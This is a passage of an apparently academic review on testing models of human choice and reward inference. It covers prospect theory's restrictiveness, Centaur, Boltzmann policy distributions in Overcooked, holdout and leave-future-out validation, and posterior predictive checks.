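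For the 25 Zurich lotteries with gains, prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.28 and a completeness of 95%. Fudenberg and colleagues compared it with *disappointment aversion*, a model in which people especially dislike outcomes below a lottery's certainty equivalent. That model has a restrictiveness of 0.47 and a completeness of 27%.

Subtracting restrictiveness from 1 puts the two measures on the same scale. Prospect theory removes 72% of the baseline's error on randomly invented rules and 95% of the removable error on real answers, so it would have achieved much of its success with almost any sensible data. Disappointment aversion removes 53% of the error on invented rules but only 27% on real answers. Its restrictions seem to rule out the patterns that people show.

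The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's restrictiveness. Prospect theory's weighting function has one parameter for curvature and another for overall height. The height parameter makes the model much more flexible but improves completeness only slightly. The curvature parameter improves completeness a lot and reduces restrictiveness only a little, so it probably captures part of how people treat probabilities.

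The restrictiveness of prospect theory is higher for more complicated lotteries, rising to 0.57 for a set with three outcomes and 0.83 for a set with six. A good fit to the six-outcome lotteries would therefore be much stronger evidence for the theory than its fit to the Zurich lotteries. Changing the definition of a sensible rule had less effect. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the requirement that better lotteries get higher values, restrictiveness on the Zurich lotteries was 0.29 instead of 0.28.

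*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) combines a theory's fit and flexibility in one number, *probabilistic completeness*. This measure scores a theory over a distribution of its possible predictions, while ordinary completeness uses only the best-fitting one. Each parameter setting that fits badly lowers prospect theory's score, much as it would lower a flexible model's marginal likelihood.

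### Programs that could have fitted anything

Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extended restrictiveness to procedures whose possible predictions nobody can list. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write a program that predicts certainty equivalents from example lotteries. In one version the model wrote the program without running any code, and in another it worked as an agent that could test its ideas on the data for up to 20 rounds.

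| Procedure | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without code execution | 0.328 | 0.988 |
| Agent with code execution | 0.025 | 0.989 |

The procedures predicted people's answers equally well, but the agent could also imitate nearly any eligible rule after 100 examples, so its good score is weaker evidence about people. Completeness here is measured relative to TabPFN, a neural network that predicts from tables of data, instead of the lookup table.

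Fudenberg and colleagues also looked at the formulas in the programs. On invented data, the version without code execution used rank-dependent utility, a family that includes prospect theory, in 92% of its programs, while the agent used it in only 10%. On the real answers, both used this family every time. Since the agent rarely used the family when the data didn't require it, its consistent use of the family on real answers is some evidence that the family describes how people choose. The evidence is not strong, because the Zurich data are public and the language model may have seen them, or papers about them, during training.

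A version of prospect theory without the height parameter does well in this comparison because it is nearly as complete as the language-model procedures and has a restrictiveness of 0.584, compared with 0.123 for the full three-parameter model. These values aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.28, because Fudenberg and colleagues used a continuous range of lotteries and drew the invented rules differently.

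### Centaur: prediction without a utility function

The unconstrained network for choices13k handles only pairs of gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained one model, Centaur, to predict choices in many kinds of experiment. They fine-tuned Llama, a large language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur has no explicit utility function and predicts the probabilities of a participant's next choice from the instructions and the participant's choices so far.

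Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicts the behavior of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models. They also report that it still predicts behavior when an experiment's cover story or structure changes, and in some entirely new domains. These results make it a useful reference for how predictable people are, especially where researchers have no data on repeated choices.

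Psychologists disagree about whether such a model explains anything. One difficulty is that a lookup table of thousands of people's choices will predict a new participant's choices on the same problems well, without representing how anyone decides. Changing the cover story is a harder test, but the underlying choice problem may stay the same.

Centaur's input also includes each participant's earlier choices, so it has the higher ceiling of a model of individuals. From those choices it can learn that someone avoids risks or tends to press the left key. A cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody can't use that information, so it could predict worse than Centaur even if its account of decisions were correct for the average person. A fair comparison would also fit the cognitive model to each participant's earlier choices.

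Centaur's predictions alone also aren't enough to determine what people want. Suppose it correctly predicts that a person will turn down a risky gamble. The person may dislike risk, may have misjudged the odds or may be repeating an earlier answer, and each explanation implies a different reward. A utility model at least specifies one of them, so researchers can test that explanation with new gambles or clearer descriptions of the odds.

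As in the board game, a flexible predictor can still show where an explicit model fails. Peterson and colleagues found the problem with dominated gambles by comparing expected utility theory with their best network. If utility rises with money, a dominated gamble can never have the higher expected utility, and the mixture model treats choices of such gambles as errors unrelated to utility.

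## A cooperative cooking game: what to hold out when behavior is sequential

Centaur can use a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. Earlier choices matter even more in a game with several moves a second, because the habits a player shows in the first minute carry over to the next. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, predicted people's moves in the cooking game Overcooked from a known reward. Softmax choice did no better than random guessing, while a model that learned each player's habits during the game came close to behavior cloning. The models had different information, so comparing their scores requires care.

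### Three kitchens and a known reward

Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both players 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) collected the human games for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recruited players online and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. Laidlaw and Dragan used three of the kitchens. Players easily collide in Cramped Room, have to coordinate their routes in Coordination Ring, and can't serve a soup alone in Forced Coordination. Each game lasts about 1,200 steps, or about three minutes.

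Laidlaw and Dragan predicted each action from everything that had happened in the game so far. They compared softmax choice and their own model with a self-play agent, which learned to play well with a copy of itself, and a clone, which was a neural network trained to imitate people in a separate set of games.

With six actions, random guessing scores −log 6, or −1.79, per step. Laidlaw and Dragan plot the models' scores as bars without giving the values. In all three kitchens, the softmax player and the self-play agent were no more accurate than random guessing, and the new model predicted nearly as well as the clone.

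### A distribution over whole policies

The usual softmax model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. As the soft Bellman equation shows, this amounts to a single decision rule, or *policy*, π, that everyone follows:

$$P(a_t\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)=\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Given the current state, the model's prediction does not depend on earlier actions. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. If the reward is known and fixed, softmax predicts route B on the fifth day with the same probability as on the first.

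The *Boltzmann policy distribution* assumes instead that each person has their own policy and keeps it:

$$P(\pi)\propto p_{\text{base}}(\pi)\,e^{\lambda J(\pi)}$$

Here J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average, λ is the rationality coefficient, and p_base says how common each policy would be if rewards didn't matter. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities after every action, and the prediction averages over the policies that remain plausible:

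$$P(a_t\mid h_t,s_t)=\int P(\pi\mid h_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,d\pi$$

where h_t is the record of all states and actions before step t.

After four days on route A, most of the probability is on policies that take route A.

Nobody can list all the policies for a kitchen, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution in three steps:

1. They built a neural network that takes the state and 1,000 random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each set of random numbers gives a different policy.
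2. They trained the network to produce policies that earn a high reward but differ from one another.
3. They simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the game so far.

None of these steps uses human data.

The base distribution draws the action probabilities in each state from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration α. A small α makes it more likely that a person nearly always takes the same action in the same state. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2, which predicted human behavior better than α = 1.

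### Two routes and ten days

Suppose two routes are equally long, and half of commuters always take route A while the other half always take route B. A softmax model fitted to all of them gives each route 50%, so its log-likelihood is log 0.5, or about −0.693, per choice, regardless of the number of commuters.

A model in which each person sticks to one route also gives a new commuter a 50% chance of either route on the first day. From the second day on, it predicts every choice with certainty. Its average log-likelihood over ten days is −0.693/10, or −0.069.

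The Boltzmann policy distribution makes less certain predictions about habits. After n days on route A, it gives route A a probability of (n + α)/(n + 2α) for the next day. The average score is −0.118 at α = 0.2 and −0.240 at α = 1.

All these models assign the same value to both routes. The large gain in predictive accuracy comes entirely from the assumption about habits, so it provides no evidence about the reward.

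### What the Overcooked scores compare

Laidlaw and Dragan set the rationality coefficient to 10 for both softmax and their own model because noisier policies earned almost nothing. They did not fit it to people's actions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* notes that using a constant is common. But softmax with a coefficient of zero guesses at random, so the best-fitting coefficient can't do worse than random on the data used to fit it, and it may do better. The poor result therefore applies to softmax with a coefficient of 10. Softmax may also have a deeper problem, because a softmax player noisy enough to resemble a hesitant person may never finish a soup, while real people hesitate all the time and still serve one.

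Most human actions in these games are "stay". A step lasts about 0.15 seconds, which is probably too short for people to choose a new action every time. If people stay 60% of the time, a model that always assigns 60% probability to staying and 8% to each other action scores −1.32, well above random guessing, even though it uses no information about the state of the game.

Laidlaw and Dragan examined this with a model that draws policies from the base distribution, ignores the reward, and updates on the person's actions. Its overall score rivaled those of the clone and the Boltzmann policy distribution, largely because it kept predicting "stay". They then removed the steps where people stayed and excluded staying from the models' predictions. The model without a reward predicted poorly and softmax looked better than before, but the clone and the Boltzmann policy distribution were still ahead.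 Knowing the reward clearly helps to predict people's active moves, though this doesn't show in the overall score.

The clone was at a disadvantage because its only input was the current state, described by hand-made features such as the position of the nearest onion, while the Boltzmann policy distribution also used the person's earlier actions. But the clone had trained on about six to eight human games in the same kitchen, and the Boltzmann policy distribution had trained on no human games. A fairer comparison is with a network that starts from scratch and learns from the person's actions during the game, without a reward. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this, and it generally predicted worse than their model.

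### Can a model that predicts badly still find the reward?

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if softmax can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it will be "impossible to infer the correct ..." when it isn't. But they left reward inference to future work.

Suppose a cook wants to reach the pot, but stays still 60% of the time, moves toward the pot 30% of the time and moves toward the serving window 10% of the time. A softmax model gives moving toward the pot a probability of 90% and the other two actions 5% each, so staying still is unlikely under the model but not impossible.

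| | Log probability per step |
|---|---|
| Random guess among three actions | −1.10 |
| Softmax, cook wants the pot | −2.13 |
| Softmax, cook wants the window | −2.71 |

With either reward, the softmax model predicts much worse than random guessing because it gives staying so little probability. That error is the same for both rewards, so the correct one still scores 58 log units higher after 100 steps.

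Inference goes wrong when the errors favor a particular wrong reward. If the commuter takes route A out of habit and the reward is unknown, fitting a softmax model will give route A a higher reward, as if the commuter liked it. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found a similar failure with simulated people who were still learning their way around a small grid. There were 25 possible rewards, so each started with a probability of 4%. When the inference assumed that the person's policy never changed, the probability of the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. Inference that allowed for learning usually did much better, even when the details of the assumed learning rule were wrong.

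The definition of recovering the reward also matters. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. An observer can do almost as well as this learner by copying its latest choice. But no method can guarantee recovering the whole reward, because a learner that always picks the first option may dislike the others or may be indifferent between all of them. If the learner instead follows softmax with increasingly accurate estimates of the reward, its choice frequencies also show how much worse the other options are.

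Laidlaw and Dragan also expect their model to improve reward learning because it predicts people better. That doesn't follow from the overall score either, because their model without a reward scores about as well on all actions but can't infer a reward.

### Five ways to hold data out

A sequence can be divided in several ways, and each one tests something different.

| Left out | What the score tests | How information can leak |
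|---|---|---|
| Time steps | Filling gaps in a game | The steps just before and after are nearly identical |
| Whole games | A new game in a familiar kitchen | The same person may have played other games |
| People | A new player | A partner's training data may include the person's moves |
| Kitchens | A new layout | The same people may have played the other kitchens |
| The future | The rest of a game, given its start | Researchers may have used later steps to choose settings |

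Holding out random time steps gives the easiest test to pass. If researchers hold out 20% of the steps, each held-out step has a 96% chance that at least one of its two neighbors is in the training data. Each step lasts only 0.15 seconds, so a flexible model can do well by copying what the person did a moment earlier or later.

Carroll and colleagues split their data by game and kept both players of a game in the same half. This avoids training on one player and testing on the partner, whose moves depend on the same events. The split keeps each person in only one half if nobody played the same kitchen twice, but not otherwise. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes a similar split, with the added condition that the two halves have similar average rewards. This condition guards against an unlucky split, but it also makes the test games more like the training games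 than a fresh sample would be.

Filtering the data also affects the score. Carroll and colleagues dropped games with very low rewards, such as those below 220 points in Cramped Room. The held-out score therefore applies to reasonably competent pairs, and models that assume near-optimal play would probably do worse on the dropped games.

In the commuting example, the choice of holdout changes which model looks best. Suppose a model fits a separate constant for each commuter. If we leave out random days, it predicts almost perfectly, because it was fitted to the same commuters' other days. If we leave out commuters, it has no constant for a new one and scores −0.693, the same as the pooled model. The model that updates day by day scores −0.069 on new commuters. We should leave out days to test a navigation app for existing users, and leave out commuters if the app has to work for new users.

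The same person may also behave differently with a different partner. Carroll and colleagues trained clones on games between two people, then used them to predict 60 people playing with AI agents. The clones predicted these people much better than self-play agents did. But people adapted to their partners during the game. In Cramped Room, for example, they learned to keep out of the way of agents that stuck to one route to the serving counter.

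### Leave-future-out validation

When people learn or adapt, researchers can score a model only on what comes after the data it has seen. *Leave-future-out validation* fits the model to the first t actions, predicts the next one, and repeats this for later values of t:

$$\text{LFO}=\sum_{t=L}^{T-1}\log p(a_{t+1}\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

T is the number of actions, and L is the smallest number of them that gives a usable fit. The states are also inputs but don't appear in the formula. Leave-one-out validation would also use the later actions.

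Suppose a player uses a shortcut 50% of the time in the first half of a session and 90% of the time in the second half, and we fit a model with one constant probability. If we hold out random actions, the fitted probability is about 70%, and the model's log-likelihood on the second half is −0.44 per action. If we fit it to the first half only, the fitted probability is 50% and the log-likelihood on the second half is −0.69 per action, the same as a coin flip. The random holdout hides the model's failure to predict learning because the training data already include some of the improved play.

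If L is zero and the model has a fixed prior, the terms add up to the log marginal likelihood of the whole sequence. In the commuting example, the updating model's total for one person is log 0.5, because the model assigned probability 0.5 in advance to that person's ten choices.

Laidlaw and Dragan's test combines two of the designs. They evaluated whole games that the clone had not trained on, and within each game they predicted each action only from earlier ones. The parameters fitted to other people stay fixed, and the model updates only its inferences about the current player.

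Refitting a complex model after every action takes a lot of computation. Researchers can instead refit after every block of actions, or reweight an old fit using importance sampling, as in PSIS-LOO, until the weights become unreliable. They can also predict further ahead: if most actions repeat the previous one, predicting the next 0.15 seconds is easy, and predicting what the player will do in five seconds better tests whether the model has captured the player's goals.

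### Standard errors and tuning

The steps of one game are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose we compare two models on 16 players with 1,200 steps each, and any two of a player's score differences have a correlation of 0.01. For m steps per player and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent steps by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+1{,}199\times 0.01\approx 13$$

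The standard error is therefore 3.6 times as large, and the 19,200 steps provide only as much information as about 1,480 independent ones. We can avoid estimating the correlation by *clustering* the standard error by person, which means adding up each person's score differences before computing the standard error, as in the planning-cost example.

In Overcooked, the two players in a game also affect each other, so the pair is a safer unit than the person. Half of Carroll and colleagues' Cramped Room games is only eight pairs, so a 95% confidence interval should extend about 2.4 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 2. Laidlaw and Dragan calculated their intervals across trajectories, which allows for the correlation between steps. If they counted a game's two players as separate trajectories, the intervals may still be somewhat too narrow.

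Choosing a model's settings on the test data makes its score too optimistic, just as choosing the best of many models does. *Nested* cross-validation keeps the two steps apart:

1. Set aside one group of people for testing.
2. Divide the remaining people into smaller groups, and use cross-validation among them to choose settings such as α and the rationality coefficient.
3. Refit the model to all the remaining people with those settings, and score it on the group set aside.
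4. Repeat with each group in turn and average the scores.

The inner split should resemble the outer one. If we tuned a model of commuters by leaving out random days, we would pick settings that rely heavily on each commuter's own record, and these could work badly for new commuters.

Laidlaw and Dragan compared two values of α and two sizes for the set of random numbers, apparently on the same human games they used in their main comparison. Because they compared so few options, the resulting bias is probably small. They also stopped training the clone when it played best with a copy of itself. It may have predicted people better at a different point in training, so its score may be a little too low.

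### Next actions and free-running play

All these scores put the model back into the real game after every action. In a *free-running simulation*, the model's own actions determine what happens next, so small errors can accumulate. Suppose a simulated cook has a 0.1% chance per step of getting permanently stuck. This would hardly affect the next-action score, but only 30% of simulated cooks would avoid getting stuck for 1,200 steps. Carroll and colleagues found that their clones did get stuck, sometimes by walking into each other repeatedly, and added a rule that made a clone act randomly after three steps in the same position.

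*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of performance in Minecraft. In 18 recorded sessions, half with a human assistant, five people built houses from a visible blueprint. The known reward was one point for each correct block and minus one for each wrong one. The table shows how well four models predicted the behavior of people building alone, and how much of a house each model built when it ran freely.

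| Model | Log probability per action | Built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal player with some randomness | −12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Tree search without human data | −6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | −1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with tree search | −1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The near-optimal player, which approximates softmax choice, predicted people's actions worse than a uniform guess among 20,000 actions (a score of −9.9). The clone predicted single actions best but built houses far too slowly. Adding a search for high-reward actions slightly worsened the next-action score but brought the building speed close to that of people. Choosing a model by next-action score alone would have selected the clone.

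Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a clone with memory predicted people better than one given only the current state. One reason may be that memory lets the clone infer a player's skill, which supports the concern about the clone in the earlier Overcooked comparison. They scored the clones by cross-validation, but with only five people, even a correct split by person gives little evidence about players in general.

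In their data, the presence of an assistant also matters. On sessions with an assistant, a clone trained only on people building alone scored −2.15, and a clone trained on assisted sessions scored −2.06. A clone trained on both kinds scored −1.99, so doubling the data helped about as much as training on the right kind.

The clones with tree search generally worked best as simulated partners for training an assistant. In a test with real people, an assistant trained this way significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human.

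Free-running clones can also miss some of the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares cloned and human Overcooked players by their share of the team's deliveries and of the onions put in pots. In three kitchens, the clones did not cover the full range of human play. An agent could therefore do well with clones but fail with people who divide the work differently.

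Researchers still use simulated partners in place of people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports agents' rewards with such partners in the five original kitchens. It also infers the partner's actions from changes in position and measures how well an agent predicts them. Staying still and putting an onion in a pot both leave the position unchanged, so this measure alone can't distinguish them.

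## Tracking a moving target: posterior predictive checks

In Overcooked and Minecraft, some models predicted single actions well but behaved unlike people once they ran freely. A posterior predictive check tests for such failures by comparing simulated and real behavior on chosen statistics. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, ran a simple version on data from people who followed a moving blob with a mouse. A model with mistaken beliefs and a penalty on effort matched the timing of people's movements better than a model of vision alone. The value of such a match depends on the statistic, because a fitted reward model reproduces some statistics almost automatically.

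### Four models of following a blob

The data came from an earlier experiment by Bonnen and colleagues. Three people used a small red cursor to follow a blurry blob, which moved in random steps across a noisy background. The blob came in six widths, some much harder to see than others. The same people also took a standard vision test in which they compared the positions of two of these blobs, shown one after the other. The test gives a separate estimate of how precisely each person saw the blob.

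The reward in this task is a cost that the person tries to keep low. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{cost}=\sum_t\Big[(\text{target}_t-\text{cursor}_t)^2+c\,u_t^2\Big]$$

where u is the size of the movement at each time step and c is the cost of effort. Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each containing the previous one as a special case.

| Model | What the simulated person does | New parameters | Where they belong |
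|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Estimates the target's position as well as possible | Perceptual uncertainty σ | Rationality model |
| Optimal actor | Also moves a cursor toward the estimate | Movement noise, uncertainty about the cursor | Rationality model |
| Bounded actor | Also avoids large movements | Effort cost c | Reward |
| Subjective actor | Also misjudges how the target moves | Assumed randomness of the target's position and velocity | Rationality model |

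In every model, the simulated person always makes the best movement given their beliefs. Behavior varies because vision and movement are noisy, not because of softmax choice.

The ideal observer's estimates of perceptual uncertainty were known to be much larger than those from the vision test. Each addition to the model could explain part of the excess in a different way. Movement noise accounts for jitter unrelated to the target, and the effort cost accounts for a cursor that trails farther behind than blurry vision would explain. Mistaken beliefs can account for overshooting the target and then correcting. Straub and Rothkopf took these additions from earlier research on movement rather than adding one each time a check failed.

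### How effort can look like poor eyesight

A simplified case shows why leaving out the effort cost distorts the estimate of vision. Suppose the target's steps have standard deviation q, and two people always know where their own cursors are.

The reluctant tracker sees the target perfectly but dislikes moving. The cheapest strategy is to close a fixed share of the gap at each step:

$$L=\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4c}}$$

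With no effort cost the share is 1, and with c = 2 it is one half.

The nearsighted tracker doesn't mind moving but sees the target with an error of standard deviation σ. The best estimate comes from a *Kalman filter*, which moves the old estimate a fixed share of the way toward each new observation. The formula for that share is the same, with σ²/q² in place of c, so it is also one half if σ² = 2q². In both cases the cursor follows the rule

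$$\text{cursor}_{t+1}=\tfrac12\,\text{cursor}_t+\tfrac12\,\text{target}_t+\text{noise}$$

The nearsighted tracker's noise comes from the eyes and has a standard deviation of 0.71q. If the reluctant tracker's hand shakes by the same amount, the two trackers' observed behavior has the same distribution. Someone who fitted a model without an effort cost would conclude that both see poorly.

When Straub and Rothkopf simulated people with effort costs, the ideal observer and optimal actor models both overestimated perceptual uncertainty. The ideal observer was further off because it also lacks movement noise.

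Changing the task can distinguish the two trackers. If the target's steps double, the nearsighted tracker closes 73% of the gap at each step, because large steps stand out from the visual noise, while the reluctant tracker still closes half. Making the blob clearer would also speed up only the nearsighted tracker. Straub and Rothkopf used this kind of variation. They assumed that effort cost and movement noise were the same for all six blob widths, but let perceptual uncertainty differ.

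### What the simulated tracking matched and missed

To check the fit, Straub and Rothkopf simulated 20 trials each from the ideal observer and the subjective actor and compared them with the data using a *cross-correlogram*, which gives the correlation between the target's velocity and the cursor's velocity at each delay. The delay at its peak shows how long the person lags behind the target, and its width shows how long each movement of the target keeps affecting the cursor.

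The subjective actor's cross-correlogram had a correlation of 0.86 with the real one, compared with 0.61 for the ideal observer. This comparison can't separate the effects of effort, movement noise and mistaken beliefs, because the subjective actor has all three. On WAIC, the two models without an effort penalty did worst, and the subjective actor did best for all three people.

The correlation between cross-correlograms also ignores their height. If the reluctant tracker had a steady hand, the cross-correlogram would be 0.87, 0.43 and 0.22 at delays of one, two and three steps. The nearsighted tracker's would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.13. The two curves have a correlation of 1, even though the nearsighted tracker's cursor follows the target much less reliably.

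Straub and Rothkopf ran their simulations at the posterior mean rather than drawing parameter values from the posterior, and they did not report a p-value. This makes it hard to tell how far their correlation of 0.86 falls below what a correct model would produce. Comparing two sets of simulations from the same model would have provided that benchmark.

The vision test provides a stricter comparison because its results did not constrain the models' estimates. For the five clearer blobs, the subjective actor's estimates of perceptual uncertainty were 2.39 times as large as the test's, and the ideal observer's were 3.46 times as large. The original article gave these ratios as 1.20 and 1.73 because the code had multiplied the test results by √2 instead of dividing them, as Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explained in *Correction*. They kept their conclusions, and the subjective actor is still closer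 to the test, but its corrected ratio no longer suggests near agreement.

For the faintest blob, the ratios rose to 4.40 and 5.87. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up on a target they can barely see, or that the eye combines information over a longer time when contrast is low. The first explanation would change the reward, because the effort cost should then vary with contrast, while the second would change the rationality model.

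They also fitted the models to three people who followed a target with a finger while the size of its random steps varied across five conditions. They fitted each model to four conditions and predicted the fifth, which tests the difference between the reluctant tracker and the nearsighted one. The subjective actor predicted best overall. By WAIC, it was best for two of the three people, and the bounded actor with correct beliefs was best for the third.

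### The posterior predictive algorithm

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) set out the general method in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*. It needs a posterior distribution for the parameters and a discrepancy statistic T, such as the number of times a commuter changes routes.

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set with those values, with as many people and choices as the real one.
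3. Compute T for the simulated data.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and compare the real value of T with the simulated ones.

The *posterior predictive p-value* is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one:

$$p=P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big)$$

Here y is the real data and y^rep is a simulated data set. A p-value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in the respect being tested. The p-value is not the probability that the model is correct. It also doesn't show the size of the misfit, so Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the test statistic for the real data against its simulated values.

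Researchers also have to decide what stays fixed in the simulations. In a tracking task, they can give the simulated person the same target path as the real person. In a study of many people, they can simulate either the same people, using the parameters fitted to each, or new people drawn from the population. Simulating new people is a harder test because the model must also describe how people differ.

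### Why the p-value is conservative

If a model is correct, an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of studies. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 because the check uses the data twice, first to fit the parameters and then to judge the simulations. Fitting pulls the simulations toward the real data. The remaining uncertainty about the parameters then spreads the simulations out, making the real data look even less unusual.

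We can calculate the size of this effect for large data sets and a weak prior. Let s² be the variance of T between samples, and let R be the share of it that the fitted parameters absorb. The difference between the real T and the fitted model's expected value has variance (1 − R)s², while the simulated values have variance (1 + R)s² around that expected value. A correct model fails a 5% check 5% of the time if R is 0, only 0.2% of the time if R is one half, and never if R is 1. For the same reason, a wrong model becomes harder to detect as R increases.

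Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, gives an extreme example. Under the prior, a quantity is probably within about 100 of zero, but a precise measurement gives 500. The posterior moves to 500, so a new measurement is about equally likely to be higher or lower, and the p-value is 0.486. Gelman objects to calling this conservative, because the fitted model describes the average well and a check of the fitted model should show that.

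The p-value is not always conservative, either. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, 2014) shows that a correct model can fail a 5% check up to 10% of the time, and gives cases that reach this limit.

Hjort (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, proposes correcting the p-value by running the check on many data sets simulated from the prior and the model. The corrected value is the share of simulated data sets whose p-value is no larger than that of the real data. The model must be refitted to each simulated data set, which is slow if every fit involves solving a planning problem many times.

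### Feature totals test almost nothing

For reward models, the double use of data matters most when the statistic is one of the model's own features. Consider the softmax over whole routes that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi trips. If driver i took route τ_i, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\sum_i f(\tau_i)-\sum_i\log Z_i(\theta)$$

where f gives a route's feature totals, θ contains the reward weights, and Z_i adds up exp(θ·f) over all the routes available on trip i. The derivative of log Z_i is the average of f under the model, which is why the search for the best weights stops when the observed and expected feature totals match:

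$$\sum_i f(\tau_i)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}_\theta[f\mid\text{trip }i]$$

Any feature with its own weight therefore has the same total in the data and, on average, in the simulations. If the model has a weight for left turns, simulated drivers make as many left turns on average as real drivers do, and R is 1 in the notation above, even if the real drivers were following a faulty navigation app.

The same is true of any weighted sum of the features, including the total fitted reward. It is also true of the likelihood, because the routes enter the first formula only through their feature totals. Two groups of drivers who make the same trips with the same totals get the same fitted reward and likelihood, however different their routes are.

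A strong prior or a penalty on large weights makes the match less close, and random transitions make it approximate. But with plenty of data and a weak penalty, a plot showing that simulated drivers match real ones in travel time, distance and turns mostly confirms that the fitting software worked.

### Statistics outside the features

A useful statistic measures something that the fit did not force the model to reproduce.

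| Statistic | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|
| How often a person repeats a choice in the same state | Habits, or lasting differences between people |
| Share of paths that return to a place already visited | People get lost or change goals, or the model is too noisy |
| Length of the longest 5% of paths | Rare long detours, which the average length hides |
| Number of switches between options | Habits, learning, or private reasons that last for days |
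| Spread of a feature total between people | People have different rewards |

The last row uses a feature, but it measures the spread between people rather than the total. A model with one set of weights for everybody can match the total number of left turns exactly and still miss that some drivers never turn left.

Statistics are most useful when rival explanations predict different values for them. For the two trackers, we could check how much the lag shrinks when the target's steps get larger. The average lag in a single condition would not help, since either explanation can reproduce it.

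It is best to choose the statistics before looking at the data. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, a correct model with uniformly distributed p-values would fail at least one 64% of the time.

### A worked check: one commuter and two routes

Suppose a commuter takes route A on 12 of 20 days and route B on the other 8, and switches routes only four times. The softmax model has a single weight, the preference for route A, which sets a fixed probability of taking that route each day. If every probability was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior for this probability has a mean of 59% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. We draw probabilities from the posterior and simulate 20 days of choices with each.

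| Statistic | Real data | Simulated average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on route A | 12 | 11.8 | 0.55 |
| Switches between routes | 4 | 8.8 | 0.047 |

The p-value for the number of days on route A is uninformative because that number is the model's only feature total. The p-value for switches is the share of simulations with four or fewer switches. This value, 0.047, looks borderline, even though the model switches about twice as often as the commuter does.

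The evidence is stronger than that, because the real commuter used both routes often and still rarely switched. In about three quarters of the simulations with so few switches, the simulated commuter took route A on at least 16 days, which left little room for switching.

We can remove this problem by keeping the number of days on route A fixed. The model gives every ordering of 12 A's and 8 B's the same probability, so we can shuffle the real days instead of simulating new ones. Of the 125,970 possible orderings, 790 have four switches or fewer, which gives a p-value of 0.006. This check doesn't depend on the fitted weight, so it doesn't use the data twice. Gelman and colleagues' general method allows for holding features of the data fixed in this way.

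The failed check shows that the days are not independent, but it doesn't show why. The commuter may follow habits, roadworks may have closed one route for a week, or the commuter's preference may have changed.

### A good next-step score and a bad simulation

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) warned that a model can predict each choice well and still fail to produce the behavior of interest. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* retells their example, in which a simulated learner chooses between two options that sometimes swap payoffs. A model that tends to repeat the last choice predicts the learner's choices better than a win-stay, lose-shift model, which repeats a choice after a payoff and switches otherwise. But the repeating model ignores payoffs, so it can't adapt when the payoffs swap.

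Suppose one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap every 25 trials. Over 100 trials, the learner switches options after 2 of the 75 trials with a payoff and after 8 of the 25 without one. The best-fitting repeating model repeats the previous choice 90% of the time, and the best-fitting win-stay, lose-shift model deviates from its rule 19% of the time.

| | Log probability per choice | Time on the better option |
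|---|---|---|
| Learner | – | 92% |
| Repeating model | −0.33 | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.49 | 67% |

The repeating model scores well because each prediction starts from the learner's real last choice, which already reflects the payoffs. When the model runs freely, it starts from its own last choice, and it does no better than chance.

Scoring the models on held-out choices wouldn't reverse their ranking, because the learner repeats most of those choices too. The check has to simulate whole sessions and compare them with real ones. Neither model is adequate here. Win-stay, lose-shift wrongly predicts a switch after a single loss, when the learner usually stays, and this lowers its score.

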